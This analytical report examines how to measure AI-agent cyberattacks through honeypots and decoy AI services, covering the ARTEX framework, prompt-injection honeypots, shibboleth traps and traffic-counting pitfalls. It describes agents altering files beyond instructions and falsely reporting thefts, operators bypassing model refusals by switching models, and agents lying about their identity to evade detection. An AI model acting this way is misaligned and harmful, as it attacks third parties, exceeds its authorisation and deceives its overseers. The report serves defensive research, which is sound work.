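Check Point is a security company whose management servers control its customers' firewalls. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* describes a campaign against these servers at 22 or more organisations, with confirmed attacks between 17 October and 2 November 2026. The attacker used 99 internet addresses and ran operations through a hijacked file-sharing server. GreyNoise watched that server closely and recorded more than 1,400 network sessions and 800 traces of typed or scripted commands.

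These records show that the attacker used a lot of automation, including at least 30 scripts and one task sent to 24 Check Point servers in numerical order of their addresses. They also show what GreyNoise calls hands-on-keyboard activity, meaning that someone appeared to be typing commands. This activity stopped for about seven hours each day, which could mean a person was sleeping, though GreyNoise puts little weight on the timing.

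GreyNoise "believes", but has not established, that the attacker used language models and agents, "like most modern attacks". It also "suspects" that the attacker used separate agent systems for finding targets and breaking in.

GreyNoise's most specific reason for suspecting AI agents is that the attacker broke in again despite already having a way to log in. On 5 October the attacker planted a key that allowed direct login to the file-sharing server. Two weeks later, the attacker's automation broke in through the original flaw and tried to install malware, which failed to download. The attacker didn't log in directly until the next day. GreyNoise suggests that a system of several agents may have failed to pass along information about the key. But two people who didn't talk to each other, or one person who forgot to update a script, could have made the same mistake.

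GreyNoise may well be right, since it has seen many attacks that it has not described publicly. But the published evidence supports only classifying the campaign as "unknown". If analysts expect most modern attacks to involve agents and record each ambiguous case as agent-run, the trend will partly reflect their expectations.

### Agentic offensive frameworks and ARTEX

An agentic offensive framework is a harness built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the framework turns it into tasks for several agents. The agents run standard security tools, read the output, decide what to try next and write up what they find. The operator follows their progress on a web page called a console. The framework typically has no language model of its own, so the operator connects it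 to one from an outside company.

ARTEX is the best-known example. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, after reports that criminals were using it. The developer denied any part in the attacks. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that copies and modified versions still circulate, including AntiFox, which attackers have used to search for cloud credentials. Similar frameworks include CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI, and some operators run several at once.

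Check Point, whose servers came under attack in October, also has a research group that studied how criminals use ARTEX. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that 2,557 systems hosted the framework at some point and that 1,608 of them were live and open to the internet. Ten systems were so poorly configured that researchers could read their full databases. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), these contained the operators' instructions and the steps the agents then took.

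One operator gave AI agents 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency, with no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective. They found serious flaws, including exposed databases. One agent came across cloud credentials that let it alter files on a cryptocurrency service's download site, and did so without anyone suggesting it.

Some of the campaign's agents reported successful thefts because a website's software had returned the word "success", but the attacker's wallet stayed empty. Agents' own records are therefore a poor basis for counting successful attacks.

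Another operator used agents to attack ten unofficial shops that sign iPhone apps, and over two weeks mostly asked them for progress updates. The agents collected more than 300 signing certificates, three of which passed every check. Check Point estimated the model costs at $700 to $1,500, according to IT-Online.

These are the clearest examples of mostly autonomous agents, because the databases show how little the operators typed. Check Point found that the campaigns were mainly opportunistic, so attacks like these could raise the baseline rate. But ten badly secured systems may not be typical of the rest.

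CrowdStrike, another security company, had similar evidence from a campaign against South Korean banks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker's machines hosted ARTEX and open folders containing instructions and session histories for Claude Code. CrowdStrike observed the use of AI, but inferred with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money.

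The proof of AI use in the FortiGate, ARTEX and South Korean cases came from machines that attackers had left unsecured. Attackers who secured their machines would leave no such proof, so the documented cases probably understate how many attackers use AI, by an unknown amount.

The number of victims also doesn't show how much an attack relied on AI. CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or about 13 a day, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FortiGate attacker, who is not known to have used agents, took over about 15 devices a day, but did so by guessing weak passwords, which may have been easier.

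### The FBI's advisory

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several campaigns at once, and that its traffic is noisy enough to set off alerts.

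The FBI's three-hour figure draws on data from Microsoft, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. Microsoft had investigated an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells cloud backup. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that ARTEX automated up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in that attack, and that the attackers gained privileged access to some customers' systems in less than three hours. The FBI's figure may therefore rest largely on one campaign. It also describes the fast intrusions and doesn't give a typical time.

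Infosecurity Magazine writes that the ConnectWise compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. However, IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* says that the attackers tried to sign in to that many, and that the figure does not represent confirmed breaches. The IBTimes UK account is likelier, because Soha also describes sign-in attempts.

The advisory's most widely repeated figure is "more than 1,600" exposed ARTEX consoles in early November. The Vanguard USA says the news site The Record traced this figure to Censys, a company that scans the internet. But Censys had published a count of 1,465, and Check Point's count of 1,608 is a closer match.

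The count covers only control panels that people left open to the internet, so it misses any behind a firewall. Some of the panels it includes may belong to authorised testers, and others may be idle. About 650 of the hosts that Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, so a few customers may have set up a large share of them.

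Censys also found that 155 of the hosts were running something else it classes as a threat. This count doesn't show what share of the hosts criminals run either, because the class includes legitimate testing tools, such as a scanner by ARTEX's developer, and a criminal may run ARTEX alone.

Estimating an attack rate from the number of consoles would require knowing how many of them attackers control and how many exploit attempts each one makes per day. One console might make none while another tries to exploit hundreds of targets. A rise in the number of consoles would show that the framework was spreading, but not that attacks were increasing.

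### Attacks that only look like AI

AI companies run crawlers, programs that visit websites to collect pages. A crawler gives its name in each request, but any program can give the same name. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* reports that between 28 July and 23 August 2026, scanners searched websites for passwords and cloud keys using the names of six crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

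The requests came from 824 addresses, none of which was on the lists that these companies publish for their crawlers. The scanners never requested robots.txt, the file that sets a website's rules for crawlers, though Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than any other file. One of the forged names, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions, although no Google crawler sends it. GreyNoise found that the same scanning software had used more than 1,500 names in 90 days, most of them names of ordinary browsers.

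An analyst who sorted this traffic by its forged names would have wrongly reported a surge of attacks by AI crawlers. The attackers may have used a model to write their scanner, but the forged names are not evidence of that.

Another mistake is to treat attacks on AI software as attacks by AI. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that AWS's honeypots recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Attempts on other technologies rose by about 80%.

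AI servers attract attackers because they often hold cloud credentials and offer computing power. An ordinary scanner can exploit a flaw in an AI server as easily as a flaw in a printer. AWS's decoys also recorded ARTEX agents searching for keys to AI services, so some of the attempts come from agents. But the ninefold rise reflects what attackers targeted, and would be the same if every attempt had come from a script.

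### What model providers see

A company that runs a language model can read the requests attackers send to the model, including those for help with tools whose traffic would look ordinary to a victim. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Most of the misuse was therefore preparation, which victims can't see.

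About 80% of the accounts misused the Claude Code agent, but the share that launched agent-run attacks may be smaller, because an agent can write malware on the attacker's own computer without ever contacting a victim.

Over the year, the mix moved somewhat towards live operations. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The rating combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so it does not measure the number of attacks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the percentages may not hold for all banned accounts, let alone all attackers.

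The highest score went to GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. Its agent scanned services, broke into a web server, stole keys and used them to gain more access, choosing its own next steps. People directed the final download of the stolen data. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* gives Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at key decisions. The campaign is a clear case of a supervised agent, but it was espionage against about 30 organisations, so it does not add to the rate of opportunistic attacks.

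Anthropic can see only its own customers. In the ten ARTEX databases that Check Point read, DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common, and only three systems were set up to use American models. When Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused some requests, the operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model. A provider that gets better at blocking attackers may therefore see less of their activity, so a fall in bans would be weak evidence that attacks had fallen.

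Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, avoids this limit by studying prompt logs and other files that attackers leave on computers, whichever model they used. It found that skill still mattered a great deal. Novices produced working tools they could barely maintain, while experts built sophisticated systems.

One of Talos's cases involves React2Shell, the 2025 flaw that was drawing millions of sessions by the end of that year. An operator used AI to turn public exploit code into a system for stealing credentials. A compiled scanner narrowed an internet-scale list of targets to those that looked vulnerable, and scripts then tried to break into them.

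Talos calls the operation "explicitly agent-driven", but the operator's written instructions are mostly about how agents should research and write the code. The operator had also given the AI advance permission to test stolen credentials, so the AI may have done some of the later work. The scanning fits the definition of an AI-built tool.

Talos found that the tool mislabelled vulnerabilities and did not reliably check whether a target was vulnerable. Faults like these can waste exploit attempts on hosts that aren't vulnerable. The owners of those hosts would have seen what looked like ordinary React2Shell attempts.

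## How to find AI agents in honeypot traffic

The React2Shell attempts looked ordinary because scripts sent them, so a honeypot could not have revealed the AI behind them. A honeypot is more likely to detect an agent that visits it directly, because the agent reads each reply before choosing its next step. Its operator can put something in the reply that a language model will react to and a script will ignore.

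### Planted instructions and response times

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, put such a honeypot online in October 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) modified Cowrie, a popular decoy that imitates a server with SSH login. They planted text addressed to language models in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some files. In one message, written as if by the agent's own user, they told the agent to enter a meaningless command before continuing. In another, they told it to add the name of the first US president to a command.

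This technique is a prompt injection, which is text that an AI system reads during its work and mistakes for an instruction. A script that sends a fixed list of commands will not answer the question about the president, but a person could, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. Their own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so a fast reply rules out a person but not a script. Reworr and Volkov therefore counted a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it both followed an instruction and replied quickly.

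The honeypot ran on ten addresses in various countries. To attract visitors, the researchers gave it domain names that sounded like sensitive government systems and had it listed on Shodan and Censys, two search engines for exposed hosts. In about three months it recorded 7,584,034 interactions. One visitor followed a planted instruction and passed the timing test. Seven others followed a planted instruction but failed the timing test, so they were counted only as possible agents.

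The label "confirmed" overstates the evidence that this visitor was an AI agent. Its median response time was 1.7 seconds, right at the limit, and Reworr and Volkov couldn't get it to reveal its instructions. One of the other suspects often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and they thought it was probably a person who had played along. The honeypot also couldn't show who had sent the confirmed agent, which may have belonged to another researcher rather than a criminal.

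### What one agent in 7.6 million means

The project put AI agents' share of attacks at about 0.0001%. That figure fits a count of all eight suspected agents out of 7,584,034 interactions, or 0.000105%. Counting only the one confirmed agent gives 0.000013%.

A count of one is also very uncertain. If agents arrive independently of each other, the number that turns up in three months follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For a count of one, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from 0.025 to 5.6 agents every three months. An average of 5.6 would produce one agent or none only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.025 would produce at least one agent just as rarely. The confirmed share could therefore be anywhere from 0.0000003% to 0.00007%.

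That interval covers only the agents that the honeypot recognised. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that it recognises an agent that visits. To estimate how many agents visited, divide the count and both ends of the interval by *d*:

| Detection rate | Estimated agents | 95% interval | Upper end as a share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.00007% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.05 to 11 | 0.00015% |
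| 10% | 10 | 0.25 to 56 | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.5 to 557 | 0.007% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because Reworr and Volkov tested their method on agents they had built themselves with one model, and attackers may have used others. But even if the honeypot missed 99 of every 100 agents, they would have made up less than 0.01% of what it recorded, so AI agents were almost certainly a tiny part of its traffic in late 2024.

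The share of agents also depends on the denominator. One password-guessing bot can make thousands of login attempts, and each counts as an interaction, but an agent that explores a server for ten minutes counts as one agent. Dividing agents by interactions therefore makes agents look rarer than they are among visitors.

Reworr and Volkov don't report how many addresses the interactions came from. If there were 20,000, averaging about 380 interactions each, the confirmed agent would be 0.005% of the sources, and all eight suspects would be 0.04%. Those shares are about 380 times larger than the ones based on interactions, even though the underlying events are the same.

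Counting sources can overstate the number of attackers, because one operator can use many addresses. The attacker on the Check Point servers used 99. Counting interactions comes closer to measuring the baseline attack rate, which is the number of exploit attempts per host, provided that researchers also count every attempt an agent makes. Counting sources is still better for estimating how many attackers have started using agents.

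### Why planted instructions are losing force

The project continued after those three months, and Reworr and Volkov's paper gives a slightly later total of 8,130,731 attempts, still with eight suspects. Dropzone AI, a security company, later reported a total of over 12.4 million, with nine interactions that stood out. The project's online dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has since shown 16,629,593 interactions.

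Dropzone counted an extra 4.3 million interactions. At the rate in the paper, these should have included about four more suspected agents, but they included only one. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. Or agents may have been still visiting but no longer following planted instructions, which AI companies increasingly train their models to resist.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Say Shibboleth*. They sent agents running five recent models against a decoy server that seemed to hold valuable credentials. In 30 runs, they planted a message instructing the agent to report its model and harness to a web address. No agent reported its true model. The researchers copied the message almost word for word from a published one and did not try to improve it.

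Every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection while it was still attacking. In 21 runs, the server's network name had not already revealed that it was a honeypot. In 12 of those, the message led the agent to call the server a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking, but they told their operator. One ended its report with a warning for any other agent that might visit the server.

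The planted message still revealed the presence of an agent. The agents sent 27 reports to the address, either empty or with a made-up or borrowed name, while a script with a fixed list of requests would have sent none. So the old method may still detect some agents, even though it no longer identifies them. But it also lets the agents' operator learn about the decoy and keep later agents away from it.

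Response times have also become harder to interpret. When the suspected agent broke into AWS's decoy tool server, about a quarter of its actions followed the previous one within half a second. Computertrends reports that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed its approach. An analyst who expected an agent to reply within 1.7 seconds every time would have attributed those pauses to a person.

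AWS relied more on the intruder's use of unfamiliar tools with no public documentation, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). The intruder also tried five ways of getting the fake data out, switching each time one failed. This is good evidence of an agent, but an analyst has to read the whole session to find it.

### Making identification part of the job

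Pasquini and colleagues proposed a different kind of decoy, which they call a shibboleth trap. The name comes from a biblical story in which the way people pronounced one word revealed where they were from. The visitor must provide some information to get what it came for. The request looks like a normal part of the service, so it does not have to override the agent's instructions.

One of their decoys imitates a server that holds deployment keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the visitor must name the language model it uses. To get the keys, it must then write several short records, including an entry for the operator's log and a note on how to undo the change. This decoy obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs with the same five models that had never named themselves in response to a planted message. None of the agents treated the request for a name as hostile during the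 attack.

Agents often give several names. Across three decoys, 32% of runs included at least one false name, usually that of a model no longer in service. An agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 41 names, some in several spellings, and gave its true name only once. Pasquini and colleagues found that ignoring a list of common false names and taking the first valid name that remained gave the right answer in 89% of runs.

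The written records provide a second clue, because models differ in their wording. The classifier counts the overlapping strings of two to five characters in each text, giving more weight to strings that few texts contain. It averages these weighted counts across the texts from one visit and uses cosine similarity to compare the result with a stored profile for each known model. It then picks the model with the closest profile.

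How well a request works depends on how much the answers differ. For any two set-ups, meaning combinations of a model and a harness, the researchers use the total variation distance, which is 0 if both give every answer equally often and 1 if they never give the same answer. If one set-up answers "yes" 90% of the time and the other 30%, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance is 0.6. A request's score is the average distance over all pairs of different set-ups:

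*δ* = average over pairs *c*, *c′* of TV(answers from *c*, answers from *c′*)

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, so the researchers estimated it from simulated attacks. One AI system designed each decoy, and another used the visitors' records to try to tell them apart. After each attack, the attacking agent had to say whether it had thought the target was a honeypot and explain its behavior. The designer then used the answers to improve the decoy.

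In the final tests, agents running on 15 different models attacked the decoys with seven kinds of task, from finding vulnerabilities to stealing data. On the two decoys that collected both names and text, the combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The result held when the researchers tested the classifier on a harness or a kind of task absent from its training data.

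Most of that success came from agents naming themselves. The text alone identified the right model in only 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other. An attacker who knows about the method can tell an agent to lie about its name, and the researchers tested this with six models. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The text alone still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% when these agents weren't told to lie. Trusting a name only when the defender has a profile for that model brought the combined method's accuracy back up to 79%.

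The harness also leaves evidence, because harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, whether they hide passwords from the model, and whether they send several requests at once. One decoy therefore holds a reply back for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up or sends something else. Using rules written beforehand, it identified which of four harnesses was attacking in 92% of runs. Three of the failures were sessions of only four to six requests, which gave the rules too little evidence, and many opportunistic visits are that short or shorter.

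### Recognising an agent and counting agents

These percentages measure how well the method tells one agent from another. Every visitor in the experiments was an AI agent that the researchers had told to attack the decoy, so the results cannot show how common agents are among real visitors, or how often the method would mistake a script or a person for an agent.

The same is true of Trace, a method that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026. It identifies a model from the commands an agent types on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace was right in 98% of sessions, but the test was easier because it used seven models, each from a different family, in one scenario, and the test sessions came from the same conditions as the training sessions. The two success rates therefore don't show which method is better.

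*FP-Agent* (2026) compared human users with seven AI agents that operate a web browser, as both groups booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents could be told apart from the people, and from each other, by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Most opportunistic attacks leave no record of typing, scrolling or mouse movements, because the attacking program sends its requests without using a browser window.

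When agents are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. Suppose a test recognises every agent but also wrongly flags one ordinary interaction in 10,000. On Palisade's 7,584,034 interactions, it would raise about 758 false alarms for one confirmed agent. Although this test is more than 99.9% accurate, it cannot reliably measure a share of one in a million unless someone checks every alarm.

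A shibboleth trap may cause few false alarms from scripts, because a script written for other servers is unlikely to produce a sensible log entry. Human intruders are a bigger problem, because they could have a chatbot write the entry and be mistaken for an AI agent. Script writers could also add ready-made text once they know what the decoy requires.

The name a visitor gives in its web requests doesn't help identify AI agents either, as the forged crawler names showed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that the security company Cequence tracked bots that used AI agents' names while searching its customers' sites for keys and configuration files. Their visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May 2026 to about 1,450 a day at the October peak. This shows that bots posed as agents more often, but it isn't evidence that agents themselves became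 more common.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (rud.is, 2026) describes honeypots with another type of decoy, files of fake cloud credentials that trigger an alert when someone uses them. An alert proves that the visitor went beyond collecting files, but not that the visitor was an AI agent, because scripts can also test stolen credentials.

Pasquini and colleagues have begun putting their decoys on the internet and have recorded real attacks. One came from an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests had included neither the model nor the harness. The researchers describe such detections as sparse and do not give a rate. With a larger network of these decoys, researchers could at least learn which models and harnesses attackers use and how the mix changes.

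### Decoys that pose as AI services

The most direct evidence comes from decoy language model services that agents use for help, not as targets. A model does not retain earlier requests, so an agent's harness normally resends the instructions, the results so far and any notes with each call. Whoever runs the decoy can read all of this.

Amazon's honeypot network, MadPot, includes decoys that look like services for accessing language models. In a 2026 post on Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses reported that from 3 October to 5 November these decoys captured requests from agents running on ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework that criminals have adopted. The requests contained the agents' working memory from live campaigns.

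In the largest campaign, agents stole keys that give access to paid AI models. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents searched for exposed AI applications, extracted the keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model calls needed for further thefts. The operators had told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, favour companies' live systems over personal projects and grade each key by what it gave access to.

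Agents that depend on other people's model services will sometimes pick a decoy, which is probably how Amazon got their records. The evidence that an agent was involved is very strong because it includes the instructions given to the model, but the evidence of who sent them is weaker. Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China ran the campaigns, based on the language of the instructions, time-zone settings, targets and tools. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* instead applies the "moderate confidence" to the use of ARTEX, which Moses states as fact.

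The records name hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every result the agents recorded and warned that they had not necessarily broken into all of them. That caution makes sense because the earlier ARTEX databases contain agents' reports of thefts that never happened.

Symantec, another security company, caught an agent the same way in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service and received the agent's full instructions. The instructions covered about 74 tools for scanning, breaking in, stealing credentials and managing botnets, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The honeypot did not run any of the tools, so Symantec did not learn how many systems the agent had attacked.

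Neither case gives an attack rate. Symantec's honeypot logged over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these were requests to an AI service, and many may have had nothing to do with the agent. Any exploit attempts would have gone to other people's hosts. An agent that sent the honeypot a few hundred requests could have made anywhere from zero to thousands of exploit attempts elsewhere.

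Dividing Amazon's captures by MadPot's total traffic would not show how often agents attack an ordinary server. The network records nearly 2 billion interactions a day, or about 68 billion over the 34 days, so even a million requests from ARTEX agents would be only 0.0015% of the total. *OllamaDrama* (2026), which presents a honeypot that imitates a popular program for running models, describes honeypot research on AI services as "only just emerging".

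### The agents that honeypots miss

Most agents may never visit an SSH honeypot. The agents in the PaperCut campaign attacked organisations that ran PaperCut, and the ARTEX agents in Amazon's records looked for AI applications. Palisade's honeypot didn't imitate PaperCut or an AI application, so it could have recognised every agent that visited and still missed both campaigns. If an SSH honeypot recognised half of the agents that visited, but only one agent in 100 ever tried SSH, it would find one agent in 200.

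Attackers who pay for each model call have a reason to send agents only to shortlisted hosts, while still running scripts against every host. A decoy that imitates an ordinary server would then receive nearly all of the scripts but few of the agents. A decoy that imitates an AI application with a recent flaw might receive many more agents, and its results would then overstate agents' share of attacks across the internet.

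Some operators also give their agents a list of addresses. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes a campaign in September 2026 that targeted universities in East Asia with agents called Cairn. Amazon discovered the campaign without a honeypot, because the operator had left the agents' server open. A honeypot could have detected these agents only if its address had been on the list.

The same campaign shows that an agent's work can look like a script's. In one attempt on a university server, the attackers tested more than 30,000 username and password combinations, which a simple honeypot would have logged as ordinary password guessing. Infobae reports that AWS also observed a criminal who used a team of agents to guess passwords for file servers and to search for open ports using Telnet, jobs that scripts have done for decades. When an agent runs an ordinary tool, most of the traffic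 comes from the tool, so there may be no opportunity for a honeypot to test the agent itself.

AI-written scripts are even harder to find, because they look like any other script and no model is present to react to a trap. Reworr and Volkov state that their method covers only autonomous agents, not the wider range of AI-assisted attacks. Some agents can also recognise and avoid decoys, which lowers the count by an unknown amount.

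Basic honeypots make these problems worse because they give an agent little to do. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, divides attackers into scripted bots, agents and people. It found that most live honeypot studies collect large volumes of simple attacks and little else. Basic honeypots are safe and easy to run in large numbers. A realistic one can hold an agent's attention long enough to identify it, but it costs more and carries more risk if an intruder gets out of it. Researchers therefore tend to run mostly basic honeypots, which can count visits but can't identify what is visiting.

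Counts made without honeypots suggest that far more agents are on the internet than honeypots record. In November 2026, Arete, an incident response company, was tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host ARTEX. Many may be idle, and some may belong to authorised testers, but the count is still a reason to doubt that agents are as rare on the internet as they are in honeypot logs.

Researchers can follow a trend in agent visits if the honeypot's detection rate stays constant. If a honeypot always recognised one agent in ten, a doubling of its count would still suggest that visits from agents had doubled. But detection rates change as attackers adopt new models. If attackers sent four times as many agents while the detection rate fell from 40% to 10%, the count would stay the same.

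Researchers can measure how well their honeypots detect agents by regularly sending them known agents that use the models and harnesses attackers currently favour. They can also send scripts and human testers to measure false alarms. The tests need to be fairly large. If a honeypot recognised 14 out of 15 test agents, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 68% to 99.8%. Whenever researchers improve a honeypot, they need to repeat the test or keep some of the old honeypots running. Otherwise the improvement could look like a rise in attacks by agents.

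## How to tell whether the rate has changed

Researchers can measure a change in the attack rate without identifying which attacks came from AI agents. They can count all exploit attempts and test whether the total has risen by more than older causes can explain. This count also includes attempts by ordinary scanners that use AI-written exploits. But many things besides AI can raise the count, including changes to the sensors.

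### What each unit tracks

| Unit | What it tracks | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Packets per address per day | Traffic volume | Research scans, forged traffic |
| Sessions per sensor per day | Traffic volume, or roughly the baseline attack rate if the provider removes scans | The rule for where one session ends |
| Source addresses per day | Roughly how many machines take part | Forged addresses, home connections that change address, the number of sensors |
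| Exploit attempts per sensor per day | Baseline attack rate | Which attacks the sensor can recognise |

None of these units measures the compromise rate, because decoys don't record what happens to real hosts. GreyNoise says it observes attackers' techniques and scale but cannot confirm that they compromised anyone's working systems.

The units can also move in opposite directions. NICT, a Japanese government research institute, runs a telescope with about 284,000 addresses. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of packets reaching each address rose by 3%, to 2.5 million a year, while the number of source addresses sending TCP packets on a typical day fell by 14%, from 370,000 to 320,000.

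Counting source addresses gives a lot of weight to machines that do very little. In GreyNoise's data on edge systems, such as firewalls and remote-access devices, home internet connections made up 39% of the source addresses but only 22% of the sessions. The median home address appeared in only one session. Home connections also change address, so one infected router can count as several sources.

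A count of sessions depends on the rule for when one session ends and the next begins. Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016), in *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks*, recommended counting whole connections rather than packets, and treated each connection to a honeypot service as an attack. If a connection had no proper ending, they closed its record after 60 seconds of silence or 300 seconds in total. Under that rule, a connection that stayed open for ten minutes could count as two or more attacks. A slow AI agent could therefore raise the count just by pausing between actions.

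Exploit attempts per sensor per day is the best unit for this question, but it requires a sensor that replies and a rule for recognising an attempt. If a provider adds detection rules for 50 more flaws, the count will rise even if attackers change nothing. Analysts who keep the recorded traffic can solve this by applying the current rules to it. This also shows whether anyone was exploiting a flaw before it became public.

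### A flood of logs in 2025

A surge in honeypot logs reported in July 2025 shows the risk of using the wrong unit. Jesse La Grew's *DShield Honeypot Log Volume Increase*, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes a dramatic rise over the previous few months in log volume from every honeypot whose logs La Grew regularly archived. Several honeypots had produced more than 20 gigabytes of web logs in a day, and one had produced nearly 58, against an earlier record of about 35. On a chart of the past year, traffic from before the surge looked like zero.

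A few networks sent most of the requests in La Grew's table of the 80 busiest source networks, each a block of 256 neighbouring addresses. The two largest sent 35.8 billion of the table's roughly 73.2 billion requests, or 49%, and the 12 largest sent 95%. Coding agents were spreading at the time, but this concentration is a reason to be cautious about attributing the traffic to AI.

The requests were just as concentrated. The two most common web paths account for 71.3 billion requests, or 97% of the total. Sites' home pages received 38.1 billion, and the other 33.2 billion went to a page that sources linked by La Grew associate with scanning for a 2021 flaw in SonicWall devices, which companies use for remote access. The second-largest network sent 15.7 billion requests from two addresses, for only two different pages. A short script can do that, so there would be no reason to pay a model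 to choose the same request billions of times.

Most of the surge was requests for home pages, which add to traffic volume but are not exploit attempts. The surge could also have hidden more important changes. One address in the table requested more than 18,000 different pages, which looks like a broad search for weaknesses, but its 69 million requests were 0.1% of the total. If that kind of searching had doubled, nobody would have noticed it from the total number of requests.

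La Grew then removed every network that had sent more than a million requests in a day. An obvious increase remained, so the busiest networks do not explain all of it. The rest could come from similar networks that fell below the limit, such as one sending 900,000 requests a day, or from a wider increase in attacks. The diary shows the filtered data only as charts, so it's unclear which.

A better filter would limit how much any source can add, for example by counting each source once per sensor, service and day. Zhan and colleagues suggest a similar method, which counts only the first attack by each attacker on each victim. Such a count would give a source that sends a billion requests the same weight as one that sends a single request. Attackers could still inflate it by using more addresses, so analysts should report it alongside the full count.

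A few sources can also account for a large share of exploit attempts. Of the React2Shell sessions that GreyNoise recorded in 2025, 44.5% came from one hosting company's network, according to Help Net Security. Two software fingerprints accounted for 73% of the traffic, which suggests that the same few tools generated traffic from thousands of addresses. If the operator of one such tool had stopped, the number of recorded attempts could have dropped sharply while most attackers carried on.

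### When contact counts as a scan

Even a simple count of scanners depends on how many addresses the sensor covers. Kempen and colleagues compared three network telescopes over the same period in April 2025. Their own had 336 addresses in commercial clouds, a Dutch one had about 65,000, and one at the University of California San Diego had more than 10 million.

A common rule, taken from the network monitoring program Zeek, labels a source a scanner if it contacts at least 25 different addresses on one port within five minutes. Kempen and colleagues instead used 15-minute periods, in which a program sending 100,000 packets a second to random addresses would send about 226,000 packets to the San Diego telescope and seven to the cloud telescope. A threshold of 25 would therefore detect the scanner at the San Diego telescope but miss it at the cloud telescope.

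The researchers therefore chose a separate threshold for each telescope, at the point where raising it further stopped removing many sources. Their counts of sources that scanned many hosts show how much the choice matters:

| Telescope | Scanners at a threshold of 2 addresses | Chosen threshold | Scanners at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 1,200,000 | 25 | 47,010 |
| Dutch | 1,100,000 | 15 | 153,000 |
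| Cloud | 141,170 | 10 | 17,590 |

At San Diego, the higher threshold cut the count by 96% for the same traffic. Some sources moved into other categories of scanner and the rest dropped out. With a threshold of 50, only 1,098 sources would have remained. A provider that changed its threshold between two annual reports could change its reported count far more than AI agents plausibly would.

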